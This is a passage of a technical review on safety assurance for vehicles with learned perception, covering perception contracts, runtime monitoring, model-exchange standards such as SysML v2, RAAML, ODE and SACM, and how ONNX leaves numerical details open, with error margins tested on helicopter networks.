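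They tested this on simulated cruise control with three road shapes, three controllers and six kinds of weather. With perfect perception, all 54 scenarios were safe. With the real vision networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and in the other 45 the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average. In the remaining 12, according to the logs, the true state had fallen outside the set, so the theorem's assumption was false. In a separate test on new data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

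Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one of the three controllers and none with another, although all three used the same vision networks. A false assumption about perception evidently does more damage in some designs than in others, so engineers can reduce the harm without improving the network. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, report a similar benefit on a quadcopter, which landed safely on its pad with a learned set of this kind but not without one.

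Engineers can also have the vehicle check its assumptions during operation. Suppose the makers exclude fog, keep the detector that misses 6%, and add a device that, on recognising fog, keeps the vehicle parked. Even if the device recognises only half of the foggy encounters in advance, the total is 1.9 in 100,000, just within the target, provided that the fog it misses is no worse for the detector and the radar than other fog.

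That condition is also an assumption. The National Academies warn that a device that recognises the limits of the operating domain may depend on learned perception, and will then make its own errors. They also find that such devices, like novel-object detectors, rely on assumptions about the training data that nobody can check before deployment. If a fog detector uses the same camera as the obstacle detector, both could fail together, so a separate visibility sensor would be safer.

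Monitoring after deployment can show which assumptions were wrong. Bensalem and colleagues propose monitoring the whole system as well as the network. The vehicle can then ignore a misclassification that doesn't affect its driving, switch to a simpler controller when one does, and record the scene for the next round of training. Paterson and colleagues add a slower kind of monitoring, in which people ask whether the safety requirements are still right. They cite a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, it correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue on its map. The engineers had to reassess the original hazard analysis, from which all their requirements came, because it did not include this hazard.

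## Which standards let design and safety tools exchange models?

The safety engineer's limit of 3.3% misses in fog is useful to the detector team only if they also get the assumptions behind it. People can share both in a meeting, but before programs can exchange them, engineers have to connect their tools and agree on what the exchanged models mean.

### Four ways to connect tools

Engineers can keep design and safety information in one shared model, as in AADL with its error annex or the safety packages in some SysML tools. This avoids translation errors, but everyone has to accept the same language and method. *LLM-Assisted Semantic Alignment and Integration in Collaborative Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Li, Husung and Wang, 2025) describes this as rarely feasible between companies, because each has its own modelling requirements.

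Programmers can also write a translator for each pair of tools, such as the generator that turns SysML diagrams into AltaRica. If models have to travel in both directions, n tools need n(n − 1) translators. With a common exchange metamodel, or hub, each tool needs one translator into the hub's format and one out of it, so the total is 2n:

| Number of tools | Translators, pairwise | Translators, through a hub |
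|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |

Adding an eleventh tool would require 20 new translators if every pair of tools is connected directly, or 2 with a hub. The formulas overstate the saving because few organisations need every connection. If four design tools send models to three analysis tools and receive nothing back, they need 12 translators for direct connections or 7 with a hub.

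A hub can carry only what its metamodel can represent. Open-PSA's *Anatomy of the Model Exchange Format* describes a format for exchanging fault trees and event trees (diagrams that follow a starting event to its possible outcomes). The format's elements include basic events, gates, probability distributions and consequences, which are enough for the invented vehicle's first fault tree. The radar that stays on standby until the camera reports a fault is harder to represent. If two tools exchanged it as an ordinary fault tree, the order of events would be lost, even if both tools could handle that order.

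A live link lets one program read or change another's data through a programming interface (API), a fixed set of permitted requests, instead of through exported files. The safety tool can then fetch the current design each time it repeats the analysis. The data still uses the design tool's terms, so a live link also needs a translator or a common language.

### Agreeing on syntax and agreeing on meaning

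Even syntax, the set of rules for a well-formed file, can cause trouble. In the forum post *Importing profile that references a newer UML version error*, an engineer at the carmaker Stellantis describes trying to load the published files of RAAML into IBM's modelling tool Rhapsody. RAAML is a language for risk analysis that depends on the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a general software-modelling language. Rhapsody 8.4 could not determine which version of UML the files referred to. The files loaded after the engineer changed the reference to an older version.

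Rhapsody displayed an error message, but there may be none when two parties disagree about what a value means. Suppose the detector's supplier exports "missRate = 0.01", meaning the share of images, and the carmaker's fault tree program treats it as the share of encounters. The file is valid, so the program multiplies the number by the radar's failure rate as usual. A library of units would expose a confusion between feet and metres, but neither of these rates has a unit, so the exchanged model has to state what the supplier counted.

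### SysML v2 and its kernel language

The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, has tried to give SysML a more exact meaning. According to *Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification* (2025), OMG approved SysML 2.0, the Kernel Modeling Language (KerML) 1.0 and a standard API in July 2025. OMG lists all three specifications as formally published in September 2025.

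The first SysML was a profile of UML, meaning a set of extensions to UML's existing elements. Molnár, Graics and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Formal Verification of SysML v2 Models*, count its imprecise semantics and the poor exchange of models between tools among its main limitations. SysML v2 builds on KerML instead, which has three layers:

- The Root layer defines elements, the relationships between them and annotations.
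- The Core layer defines types and gives them meaning through axioms in first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there exists".
- The Kernel layer adds reusable concepts such as expressions and actions, which SysML v2 refines into parts, states and requirements.

In KerML, meaning comes from classification. A type stands for the things that belong to it, and a relationship between types restricts what can belong where. If an engineer writes that LearnedDetector specialises Detector, the semantics requires that

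for every x: if x is a LearnedDetector, then x is a Detector.

Any constraint on detectors therefore also applies to learned detectors, and every tool has to interpret it that way. In KerML, LearnedDetector is a classifier because it classifies single things. A feature classifies sequences of things, such as the pair formed by a vehicle and its detector.

SysML v2 also has a standard textual notation beside its diagrams. The invented vehicle's detector, at the stage when the team could not get below 6%, might look like this:

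```
part def Detector {
    port images : ImagePort;
    port obstacles : ObstaclePort;
    attribute fogMissRate : Real;
}
part def Vehicle {
    part frontDetector : Detector {
        :>> fogMissRate = 0.06;
    }
}
requirement def FogLimit {
    subject d : Detector;
    attribute fogShare : Real;
    assume constraint { fogShare <= 0.05 }
    require constraint { d.fogMissRate <= 0.033 }
}
```

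"Detector" is a definition, which any model can reuse. "frontDetector" is a usage, the role that one such detector plays in this vehicle. It inherits both ports, and the symbol ":>>" redefines the miss rate for this usage. A supplier can send the definition, and the carmaker can add usages without editing the supplier's file.

The requirement has an assumption and a guarantee, like the contracts in the previous section. In the first version of SysML, a requirement was a sentence with links to other elements, but here a program can compute that 0.06 exceeds 0.033 and report the violation. The program can't determine whether the team measured the 6% in light or dense fog, because the model defines "fogMissRate" only as a real number. The formal semantics defines "part", "specialises" and "<=", but what the engineer's own terms mean depends on what the engineer writes down.

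KerML's semantics is also declarative, meaning that it defines which complete descriptions of a system are acceptable. This makes it easy for a program to check an existing description. An operational semantics would instead give the steps for producing one, which is closer to what a model checker needs. When Molnár and colleagues wrote their paper, the treatment of time and execution was still under development, and SysML v2's state machines did not easily match the transition systems that model checkers use.

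The standard API gives programs full access to a model and supports shared repositories that keep versions of it, as Git does for code. A safety tool could record which version of the detector it analysed and flag the fault tree when a newer version appears. OMG (2026) launched a certification programme for SysML v2 in June 2026. The programme certifies practitioners, so it is a sign of adoption but does not ensure that two products will interpret a model identically.

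### Five verification tools

Molnár and colleagues show how five tools can analyse SysML v2 models. The group includes developers of the tools, and calls the work unfinished.

| Tool | What it analyses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SysMD | Ranges of numbers: it computes which values can satisfy all constraints | Behaviour described by state machines |
| MP-Firebird | All sequences of events that a set of rules permits, up to a chosen number of repetitions | Longer sequences; a link to KerML was still planned |
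| Gamma | State machines of connected components, using four model checkers; it also generates tests | Some functions, such as simulation or contracts, were missing or experimental |
| Imandra | Behaviour, by theorem proving and model checking; it also compares the behaviour of two versions | Anything that its translator cannot express in Imandra's own programming language |
| SAVVS | State machines, contracts and the effects of injected faults, using xSAP and related tools | Some SysML elements; support for ports was experimental |

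The comparison covers 16 kinds of SysML v2 element, from ports to verification cases. Gamma and Imandra support all 16, SAVVS 12 and SysMD 11, counting experimental support. MP-Firebird is not included because it uses its own language. Its users read through the generated sequences and look for behaviour they did not intend, so they don't have to know which property to check.

The examples are small, but two show what the tools contribute. The first is a tank between 10 and 100 centimetres high, with a width and a length of 1.0 to 1.1 metres each. A requirement limits its volume to between 1,000 and 2,000 litres. SysMD calculates that the height must be at least 82.6 centimetres, because even the largest base, 1.1 × 1.1 metres, needs that height to hold 1,000 litres. It also calculates that the volume can't exceed 1,210 litres, so the 2,000-litre limit has no effect.

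The second example is a light switch with two flags, "isOn" and "isOff", exactly one of which should always be true. Both start as false, and the model sets them only when the switch enters or leaves the state "on", so the property fails until somebody first uses the switch. A reader could easily miss this, and a similar mistake in a brake controller could leave a signal undefined from when the car starts until it first brakes.

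Molnár and colleagues propose storing each verification task in the SysML model and each result as a refinement of its task, so that other tools could identify which design a result refers to. But SysML v2 had no concise way to give the values of the flags in a particular state, so for the light switch counterexample the researchers wrote them in a comment. A program that imported this result could extract that the property failed and in which state, but not the flag values that explain why. For fault trees, the model contains even less information, only a link to an external file. A library for describing fault trees in SysML was future work.

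SAVVS comes closest to what the safety engineer needs for the braking vehicle. It could produce the cut sets of the earlier fault tree if given state machines and a fault in which the detector sends nothing. The group's examples contain no learned components, and none of the five methods, as described, would determine how often a network misses obstacles.

### Recording how much is uncertain

A miss rate of 6% is more reliable when it comes from 20,000 encounters than from 200, but the attribute in the example holds only the number 0.06. Hardware data has the same problem. Sherry and colleagues consider a flight controller that fails once in 1,000 hours of testing, which suggests a rate of 0.001 failures per hour. Even if that is the true rate, 63% of such tests would produce a different number of failures. They therefore replace the single rate with a gamma distribution, whose parameters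 are 0.5 + k and n for k failures in n hours. The standard deviation of this distribution is 82% of its mean after one failure in 1,000 hours, but only 3% after 1,000 failures in a million hours. If a format carries only the rate, the receiving engineer cannot recover k and n.

*Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (Zhang, Li and Yue, 2026) proposes an extension that would give such information a standard place. It adds concepts from another OMG standard, Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling. A belief statement records something that a particular person or group believes. An uncertainty attached to it has a kind (whether something occurs, when, or with what content) and a nature, which is aleatory if the uncertainty comes from chance and epistemic if it comes from missing knowledge. An indeterminacy source gives the origin of the uncertainty, such as missing information or insufficient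 resolution, and a measurement quantifies the uncertainty.

In these terms, the detector's 6% is a belief held by the machine-learning team, and its uncertainty is epistemic because more test images would reduce it. The uncertainty about whether the next encounter will be foggy is aleatory, and testing the detector won't change it. The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses, but a reader can't tell them apart from the numbers 0.06 and 0.05 alone. A belief can also have a duration, such as the 30 days given to one belief in the published example. A similar limit could prompt the carmaker to ask for new figures after retraining.

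That example is an adaptive cruise control with radars, cameras and laser sensors. Its decision software has two competing transitions from the state in which it waits for a signal. If the radar is not blocked, the software receives the signal and decides on the speed. If the radar is blocked, the software keeps waiting, and the model marks a collision risk with high impact. The published part of the model gives no probability for either transition. It marks the cameras and laser sensors as sources of insufficient resolution but gives no consequence, so an engineer would still have to add the consequence, which is the part that matters most for a learned detector. Zhang and colleagues tried the extension on seven cases from the literature and found that it could express them. They acknowledge that better analysis of uncertainty is so far only a possible benefit and needs empirical evidence.

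### Using a language model to match two companies' models

A carmaker and its supplier will choose different names and structures for their models even if they share a modelling language. Li, Husung and Wang use OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o to find corresponding elements in the two models. They leave both models unchanged and put the correspondences in a third package, an approach they call soft alignment. Each correspondence is labelled as fully matched, needs a complement, needs modification, or unmatched.

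The process has seven stages, from checking the syntax to exporting the result. GPT-4o summarises both models, proposes matches with a confidence score and a reason, checks them and writes the package. An engineer must approve each stage before the next begins. In the example, a manufacturer and a supplier of a load cell (a sensor that measures force) have separate models. GPT-4o fully matched the two load cells and found that the supplier's energy system needed a complement.

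It first misread the library that defines the labels and attached one of them incorrectly. After the engineer explained that a label applies to usages, not definitions, it used the labels correctly in the later stages. The researchers tested only a few models and did not report how often the proposed matches were right.

Li, Husung and Wang note that the method mainly recognises matching names and does not yet handle different levels of abstraction or different design intentions. This is a serious limitation for safety data, because two attributes called "missRate" would appear to match even if one counts images and the other counts encounters. A newer language model might also compare what the attributes mean, but its result would be a guess if neither company had written the meanings down. The method seems useful for drafting a list of matches that specialists from both companies then check.

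### RAAML for risk analysis

OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language* (2026) describes version 1.2 of RAAML, the language OMG developed for safety analysis. Version 1.2 is a beta published in September 2026, and the current formal version is 1.1, from December 2025. RAAML extends SysML with elements for FMEA, fault trees, STPA, reliability block diagrams, functional hazard assessment, ISO 26262 and security, all built on a shared core. It also includes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing safety arguments.

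Sherry and colleagues sketch how an engineer would use it on a brake control unit, which is an ordinary SysML block. The engineer marks the unit's pressure sensor as an FMEA element and gives it the failure mode "sensor stuck high". In the fault tree, an OR gate connects a sensor failure and an actuator failure to the event "loss of braking". These are all elements of one model, so an engineer can follow a link from the hazard to the part. But a program will connect "sensor fails" in the tree to "sensor stuck high" in the FMEA only if somebody has recorded that the second is a case of the first.

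The benefit of such links appears when engineers compare designs. In another example, Sherry and colleagues keep a fault tree in a SysML table, where a change to the design diagram changes the tree and vice versa. It describes an aircraft with a main flight controller, a backup and a module that monitors them and chooses between them. If these fail with probabilities p, b and m, independently of each other, flight control fails with probability

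m + pb − mpb

compared with p for the main controller alone. The backup is therefore worthwhile only if m is less than p(1 − b)/(1 − pb), which is almost the same as p. With invented values of 1 in 1,000 for p and b and 1 in 500 for m, adding the backup roughly doubles the risk. Engineers can discover this early if the probabilities are in the same model as the design.

Tool support for RAAML dates back to the beta of its first version. IBM presented Rhapsody's support in *Model Based Risk Analysis with RAAML in IBM Engineering Systems Design Rhapsody* (2021). OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language* has 19 listed open issues. Some are editorial, while others concern the definitions of security terms such as "weakness" and "vulnerability".

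Two gaps matter more here. First, OMG lists the safety of the intended functionality among RAAML's keywords, but none of the published files is specific to it. An engineer would have to use the general elements to describe fog as a triggering condition. Second, RAAML's files are profiles, which extend UML and the first version of SysML. SysML v2 uses a different extension mechanism, so a company that moves to it would have to convert or rebuild its RAAML elements. The standard libraries published with SysML v2 include one for causes and effects, but none dedicated to hazards, failure modes or fault trees (OMG, 2025).

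### Digital Dependability Identities and the ODE metamodel

A supplier may want to send a safety description of its detector without revealing the full design. The European research project DEIS (Dependability Engineering Innovation for Cyber-Physical Systems) developed the Digital Dependability Identity, or DDI, for this purpose. Armengaud, Macher and colleagues (2017), in *DEIS*, define it as all the information that uniquely describes a component's dependability. A DDI contains the component's safety requirements, the argument that it meets them, and evidence such as fault trees. The supplier issues the DDI with the component and maintains it throughout the component's life. The project also aimed to let systems evaluate each other's DDIs during operation.

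The Open Dependability Exchange metamodel, ODE, defines what a DDI can contain. *Open Dependability Exchange Metamodel* (2023) presents it as a tool-independent format for safety information in supply chains with several tiers. Its developers wrote it in Ecore, a language for defining metamodels, and according to Fraunhofer IESE's *Digital Dependability Identity*, they export it to common formats such as XML. The second version of ODE has these packages:

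| Package | Elements include | Example from the invented vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Common base element, units of time | Hours, for a hardware failure rate |
| Design | System, context, function, port, signal | The detector, its image input and its obstacle message |
| Failure logic | Failure, with separate packages for fault trees, FMEA and Markov chains | "Detector misses the obstacle", and the gates above it |
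| Dependability | Measure, maintenance procedure | Cleaning the camera lens |
| Hazard and risk analysis | Hazard, risk parameter, risk assessment | "Does not brake", with its severity |
| Domain | Standard, assurance level | ISO 26262 and the integrity level it assigns |
| Requirements | Requirement and its source | At most 3.3% misses in fog |
| Threat analysis | Asset, vulnerability, attack, attacker's goal | Forged data on the camera connection |

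In this arrangement, ODE is a hub. The DEIS project's *Engineering Framework for the Generation and Integration of Digital Dependability Identities* specifies translations into it from safety tools including HiP-HOPS and safeTbox. For models in AADL, EAST-ADL and one SysML tool, the project gives translations into HiP-HOPS, and from there into ODE. This saves work, but anything HiP-HOPS can't express is lost before the model reaches ODE. The recipient also needs a translation from ODE into its own tools.

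The project wants a DDI to reveal only what the recipient needs for safe integration. This makes commercial sense, but it leaves the supplier to decide what the recipient needs. If the DDI gave only the detector's average miss rate of about 1 in 100, and not the separate rates for fog and clear weather, the carmaker would get the wrong total, as in the earlier calculation. The supplier may not know that the rate in fog matters, because it doesn't know how the carmaker's radar behaves in fog. The carmaker would do better to specify in its order which conditions the DDI must report separately.

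### How ODE joins safety and security

An attacker can make a vehicle brake or prevent it from braking, so safety and security engineers need a shared description of what can cause these events. Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel* that ODE's second version connects safety and security badly. Their main criticism is that each node in an ODE fault tree is a "cause", which an engineer can link to a failure but not to an attack. An attack can be included only indirectly, by causing a "security violation", which ODE treats as a kind of failure. Engineers therefore can't place the steps of an attack under AND and OR gates as they can with hardware failures.

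They also find no element for a threat, and no way to state which property a security requirement protects, such as the authenticity of a message. To describe the harm from an attack, an engineer has to link the attack to a security violation, then to a failure, and then to a hazard, so security specialists can't complete their own analysis without the safety elements.

The group proposes six changes, based mainly on the automotive cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. A "threat scenario" replaces the attacker's goal, and security requirements specify the property they protect. The changes also add a "damage scenario" as a kind of hazard and remove the concept of a security violation. Attacks become a kind of failure, and an engineer can divide an attack into smaller attacks.

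They illustrate the result with an automated car that brakes without reason, so that another car hits it from behind. Their tree joins a camera fault with two attacks on the car's software, one over the network and one with a USB stick. Multiplying it out gives five minimal cut sets:

- The front camera's image is blurred.
- The camera's recognition system fails.
- An attacker gains access to the network and installs software through it.
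- An attacker forces a door open and installs software from a USB stick.
- An attacker copies the car key's signal and installs software from a USB stick.

Two of the five have only one event, and both events concern the camera. The group did not model the redundancy between cameras and laser sensors, so a real car might do better.

The criticism of the fault trees is convincing, because an engineer can't analyse a combination that the metamodel doesn't permit. But if the remedy makes an attack a kind of failure, a program that handles failures may also require a rate for it. Engineers can measure how often a radar fails, but an attacker chooses whether to attack, and may do so more often after learning that it works. ODE describes an attack by its cost, its difficulty and the time it takes, and these can't be meaningfully multiplied by a radar's failure rate. Tools could use the combined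 tree to list cut sets but should not calculate a single probability from it. Classifying every damage scenario as a hazard is also questionable, since the theft of personal data does damage without endangering anyone's life.

### SACM for assurance arguments

An assurance case gives the reasons to believe a fault tree's numbers, which the tree itself does not include. It resembles the safety case in AMLAS but can also cover other requirements, such as security. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) defines SACM, a metamodel for exchanging assurance cases between suppliers and buyers and between operators and regulators. The formal version is 2.3, from October 2023. Version 2.4, a beta from September 2026, adds a UML profile so that systems engineering tools can include assurance cases.

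SACM has separate components for arguments, for artefacts such as test reports, and for terminology. For the invented detector, the top claim might be that it misses at most 3.3% of obstacles in fog. An argument would connect this claim to a test report and to a second claim, that the foggy test images resemble the fog in which customers will drive. A reviewer can accept the report and still challenge the second claim, which would be harder to do if the supplier had sent only a percentage.

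The terminology component partly resolves the ambiguity between the five meanings of "detected". Engineers can define "detected in an encounter" once and refer to that entry from every claim. A program can then find claims that use a different term. But the definition may still be written in ordinary language, which people have to interpret. A program also can't tell whether a claim is true from its place in the structure.

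A Digital Dependability Identity (DDI) is built around the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). Armengaud and colleagues use SACM for the part of the DDI that other companies see, which fault trees and other models support. If a new test changes the detector's miss rate, engineers can use the link between the claim and the test report to find the part of the argument that needs review.

### What the standards can record about the detector

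An engineer could describe most of the detector's safety-relevant properties by combining these standards. But none of the elements and libraries described above is specifically for a trained network, its training data or its operational design domain. Engineers have to represent these with general elements, and two companies may do so differently.

| Standard | Interface | Failure modes | Contract | Evidence |
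|---|---|---|---|---|
| SysML v2 | Ports and the items that pass through them | No dedicated element; engineers can use states or an added library, such as the one in SAVVS | A requirement with assumed and required constraints | Verification cases with a verdict; links to other files |
| RAAML | Taken from the linked SysML model | FMEA entries, fault tree events and STPA elements | Taken from the requirements in the SysML model | Arguments in GSN |
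| ODE, within a DDI | Functions, ports and signals | Failures, fault trees, FMEA entries and Markov chains | A requirement for the guarantee; assumptions in the SACM argument | Safety analyses, linked to SACM claims |
| SACM | Only in a document or model that a claim refers to | Only in a document or model that a claim refers to | Claims and the assumptions behind them, usually as text | Test reports and other artefacts, linked to claims |

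## How can a trained network be described without ambiguity?

An engineer who describes the invented detector in one of these standards has to attach the trained network as a separate file, for example in the ONNX format. An ONNX file specifies most of the network's computation but leaves some details open, including how to round intermediate results. Two programs can therefore run the same file on the same image and produce different numbers. Engineers have to decide how large a difference to accept and then show that the program in the vehicle stays within that limit.

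### What an ONNX file contains

The specification that the ONNX project publishes describes a network as a graph. Each node applies an operator, such as addition or convolution, to one or more tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. Data flows from one node to another wherever an output and an input have the same name. The graph has no loops, and the file lists the nodes in an order in which a program can compute them. The invented detector's file might contain the following:

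| Part of the file | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Names, number types and dimensions | An image of 640 × 480 pixels in three colours |
| Nodes | The operators and their connections | A convolution followed by max pooling |
| Attributes | Fixed settings of a node | A pooling window of 2 × 2 pixels |
| Initializers | The weights, which are the numbers learned in training | Several million 32-bit numbers |
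| Operator-set version | Which edition of the operator definitions applies | A whole number that rises with each edition |
| Metadata | Free text under named keys | The author and the licence |

The operator-set version matters because ONNX continues to revise its operators. Once a version contains an operator marked as stable, that operator's meaning in that version must not change, so an implementer can still look up the right definition years later. Under *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a language for stating properties of networks, a verifier also reads the version from the ONNX file to find out what the operators mean.

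The format also permits some things that a safety engineer would want to forbid. The weights can be in a separate file, and a checksum for that file is optional. Without one, somebody could swap the weights without changing the main file. If a weight also appears in the list of inputs, its stored value is only a default, and runtimes (programs that execute the network) may differ in whether they let other software override it. The specification advises developers to keep constants out of the list of inputs, which avoids the problem. ONNX supplies a program that checks files, but it does not run automatically when a file is loaded, and ONNX's security documentation warns that a file can pass even if some of its nodes violate the specification.

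### What the file leaves open

An operator's name may not determine its result. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, give the example of max pooling, which moves a window across an image and keeps the largest value at each position. If the window does not fit the image exactly, the program adds padding at the edges that can never be the largest value. The training framework Keras adds it only on the right and at the bottom, whereas PyTorch adds it on opposite sides equally. Take a row of five pixels with the values 1, 5, 2, 3 and 4, and a window two pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time:

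| Framework | Windows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | (1, 5), (2, 3), (4, padding) | 5, 3, 4 |
| PyTorch | (padding, 1), (5, 2), (3, 4) | 1, 5, 4 |

Both results contain three values, so the next layer accepts either without an error. A program that converts a network from one framework to the other has to insert a separate padding step to keep the result the same.

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, by Nicolas Valot and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, finds that ONNX's operator definitions sometimes lack critical details. The format also records number types without defining what happens when a result does not fit. A signed 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127. Adding 1 to 127 gives −128 on a processor that wraps around and 127 on one that stops at the maximum. If the number were the detector's score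 for an obstacle, wrapping around would turn the highest possible score into the lowest.

The order of additions can also change the result. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so near 100 million it can represent only multiples of 8. Adding the three numbers 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in two different orders gives:

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

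In the second line, the bracket should equal −99,999,999, but the nearest representable number is −100,000,000, so the 1 is lost. A detector that reports an obstacle when this sum exceeds 0.5 would report one only if the numbers were added in the first order. Real networks mostly add numbers of more similar size, and the results then differ only in the last digits. But a single output of a convolution with a 3 × 3 window and 256 channels is a sum of 2,304 products, and an ONNX file does not specify the order in which to add them.

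Even a single computer may not always perform operations in the same order. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) says results can vary because of parallel execution and because runtimes choose between algorithms for the same operator. It cites measurements on graphics processors in which the algorithm for convolution alternated between a plain loop, matrix multiplication and two faster methods.

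### The W-shaped life cycle

Engineers often draw system development as a V. They work down the left arm from requirements to detailed design, then up the right arm, testing larger and larger parts against those requirements. The draft aviation standard ED-324 joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, data scientists prepare the data, train the network and verify that it meets its requirements. In the second, implementers turn the network into a program for the aircraft's computer and verify that the program reproduces the network.

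The model description (MLMD) links training to implementation. It records the trained network's operators, their connections and the weights, but leaves out details that concern only training, such as the learning rate. The implementers use it as their specification, as they would a written one for ordinary software.

The description should spare engineers a second verification on the aircraft's computer, but ED-324 is ambiguous about how closely the program must match the network. Gauffriau and colleagues, working from an early draft, understood it to mean that the program should reproduce the network's execution exactly. Engineers would then have to work out how the training framework performs every calculation and copy it. Valot and colleagues consider this very costly, and the work would apply to only one version of a framework that changes regularly. At the other extreme, engineers could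 repeat the whole verification on the aircraft's computer and correct whatever fails. Valot and colleagues propose a compromise in which the program may differ from the network by a limited amount.

### Four levels of detail

How much the two differ depends partly on how much the description specifies. Valot and colleagues define four levels, each of which adds detail to the one before:

| Level | What the description specifies | Example |
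|---|---|---|
| SL0, mathematics | Functions over ideal numbers and how they combine | The output is the largest value in each window |
| SL1, number formats | The format of each number and the result when a value does not fit | 127 + 1 = 127 in 8-bit integers |
| SL2, order of operations | The sequence of elementary operations and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential | (a + b) + c, and not a + (b + c) |
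| SL3, hardware execution | Where the processor keeps each value, which unit performs each operation and how it rounds | One rounding for a multiplication and addition together |

As a last example, many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single instruction. Suppose a processor that keeps three significant decimal digits calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. With separate instructions, it rounds the product 1.0201 to 1.02 and gets 0. With the combined instruction, it rounds only at the end and gets 0.0001. The compiler, which translates source code for the processor, decides which instructions to use, so at SL3 the description includes the compiler and its settings.

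If the trained network and the program match at SL3, their outputs are bit-for-bit identical. Valot and colleagues place ONNX roughly at SL0. It falls short of SL1 because it names number formats without defining overflow. Engineers must either add the missing detail themselves or allow for a larger difference between the network and the program.

### Reserving part of the allowed error

Valot and colleagues make this allowance explicit. Let f be the correct answer for an input, f₁ the trained network's output and f₂ the output of the program on the aircraft's computer. M is an error metric with a limit R. The engineers choose a reserve g and a margin ε such that

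if M(f, f₁) ≤ R − g, and |f₁ − f₂| ≤ ε for every sample, then M(f, f₂) ≤ R

The trained network must be below its limit by g for metrics where lower is better, and above its minimum by g for metrics where higher is better. The program can then differ from the network by up to ε on any sample without violating the limit or minimum.

The relation between g and ε depends on the metric. For the mean absolute error, the reserve equals the margin, because the program's error on a sample can't exceed the network's error plus the difference between their outputs. If a network's mean absolute error is 0.053 and the limit is 0.07, the margin is 0.017.

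The data scientists check the first part of the condition, for which they need the correct answers. The implementers check the second part using only the network's outputs and ε, both of which they receive with the model description, so they don't need to know which metrics the data scientists used. According to *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026), developers mostly pick the tolerances in ordinary tests of such code by hand, copy them from test to test and rarely revisit them. By contrast, engineers can justify a margin derived from R and recalculate it when the requirement changes.

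The training target of 2.8% misses in fog, suggested earlier for the invented detector, includes such a reserve, with R at 3.3% and g at 0.5 percentage points. Finding ε is harder for a detector, because a tiny shift can turn a hit into a miss. Suppose the labelled box around a pedestrian measures 40 × 100 pixels, and the predicted box shares one corner with it but measures only 30 × 70. The overlap is 2,100 of 4,000 pixels, or 52.5%, which is enough for a detection if the threshold is 50%. If the program moves the opposite corner inwards by two pixels both horizontally and vertically, the overlap drops to 47.6% and the pedestrian counts as missed.

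No simple formula covers this, so Valot and colleagues propose building a table. For each of several values of ε, engineers shift every predicted box by ε in the least favourable direction and calculate the average precision. They can then look up the largest ε that keeps the score above its minimum. For the braking vehicle, they would need a separate table of misses in foggy images, since these would not be visible in an average over all images.

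### Two helicopter models

Valot and colleagues tested the method on two networks for helicopters, both trained in Keras with 32-bit numbers. The first is a recurrent network, which processes sequences. It estimates the aircraft's weight from 16 successive samples of 20 input values. The second has three ordinary layers and estimates loads on the aircraft.

They converted both networks to ONNX with an existing exporter, then had to alter the files because the available code generators supported only some of the operators. They generated C code for the load estimator with two open-source tools, onnx2c and ACETONE. None of the open-source generators they considered supported the weight estimator's main operator, so they rebuilt that network by hand in Scade, a commercial tool for safety-critical software, and generated the C code from there. The code ran on an NXP T1042, an embedded processor.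 They also modified ONNX's runtime to try eight number formats on an Intel server.

For the weight estimator, they calculated a margin for each of eight metrics. The strictest came from R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that the network accounts for. The network scored 0.841 and needed at least 0.83, which gave a margin of 0.008. The table shows the largest difference from the trained network over 4,288 test samples:

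| Number format | Platform | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | Server | 0.0000006 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | Server | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | T1042 | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | Server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | Server | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (IEEE standard) | Server | 0.003 | Yes |
| BF16, another 16-bit floating-point format | Server | 0.02 | No |
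| 12-bit integer | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | Server | 0.03 | No |

The program on the T1042, the case closest to a real aircraft, stayed below the margin by a factor of more than 10,000. The two 16-bit floating-point formats led to different verdicts because they divide their bits differently. The IEEE format keeps 11 significant binary digits, while BF16 keeps only 8. The 64-bit version did not match the network exactly either, because it does not reproduce the rounding in the 32-bit original.

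The load estimator was tested on 2,000 samples with a margin of 0.015. Both of its programs on the T1042 differed from the network by at most 0.0000007. The results for its less precise formats are harder to use, because the published table marks two formats as failing although their rounded differences are below the margin.

A format marked "no" in the table may still be accurate enough. Staying within the margin is enough to preserve the metrics, but a program that exceeds it on one sample might also meet all eight limits. Engineers who wanted to use BF16 to save memory could check this by calculating the metrics directly from its outputs and the correct answers.

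### How reliable is the margin?

The margin of 0.008 appears to be too generous. It comes from a formula that limits how much the program can increase the network's mean squared error, on which R² depends. Valot and colleagues set the limit at

ε² + 2ε × |bias|

where the bias is the network's average error, with positive and negative errors cancelling out. This is correct if the program's deviations are unrelated to the network's errors. It is not correct in the worst case, when the program pushes every answer further in the direction in which it is already wrong.

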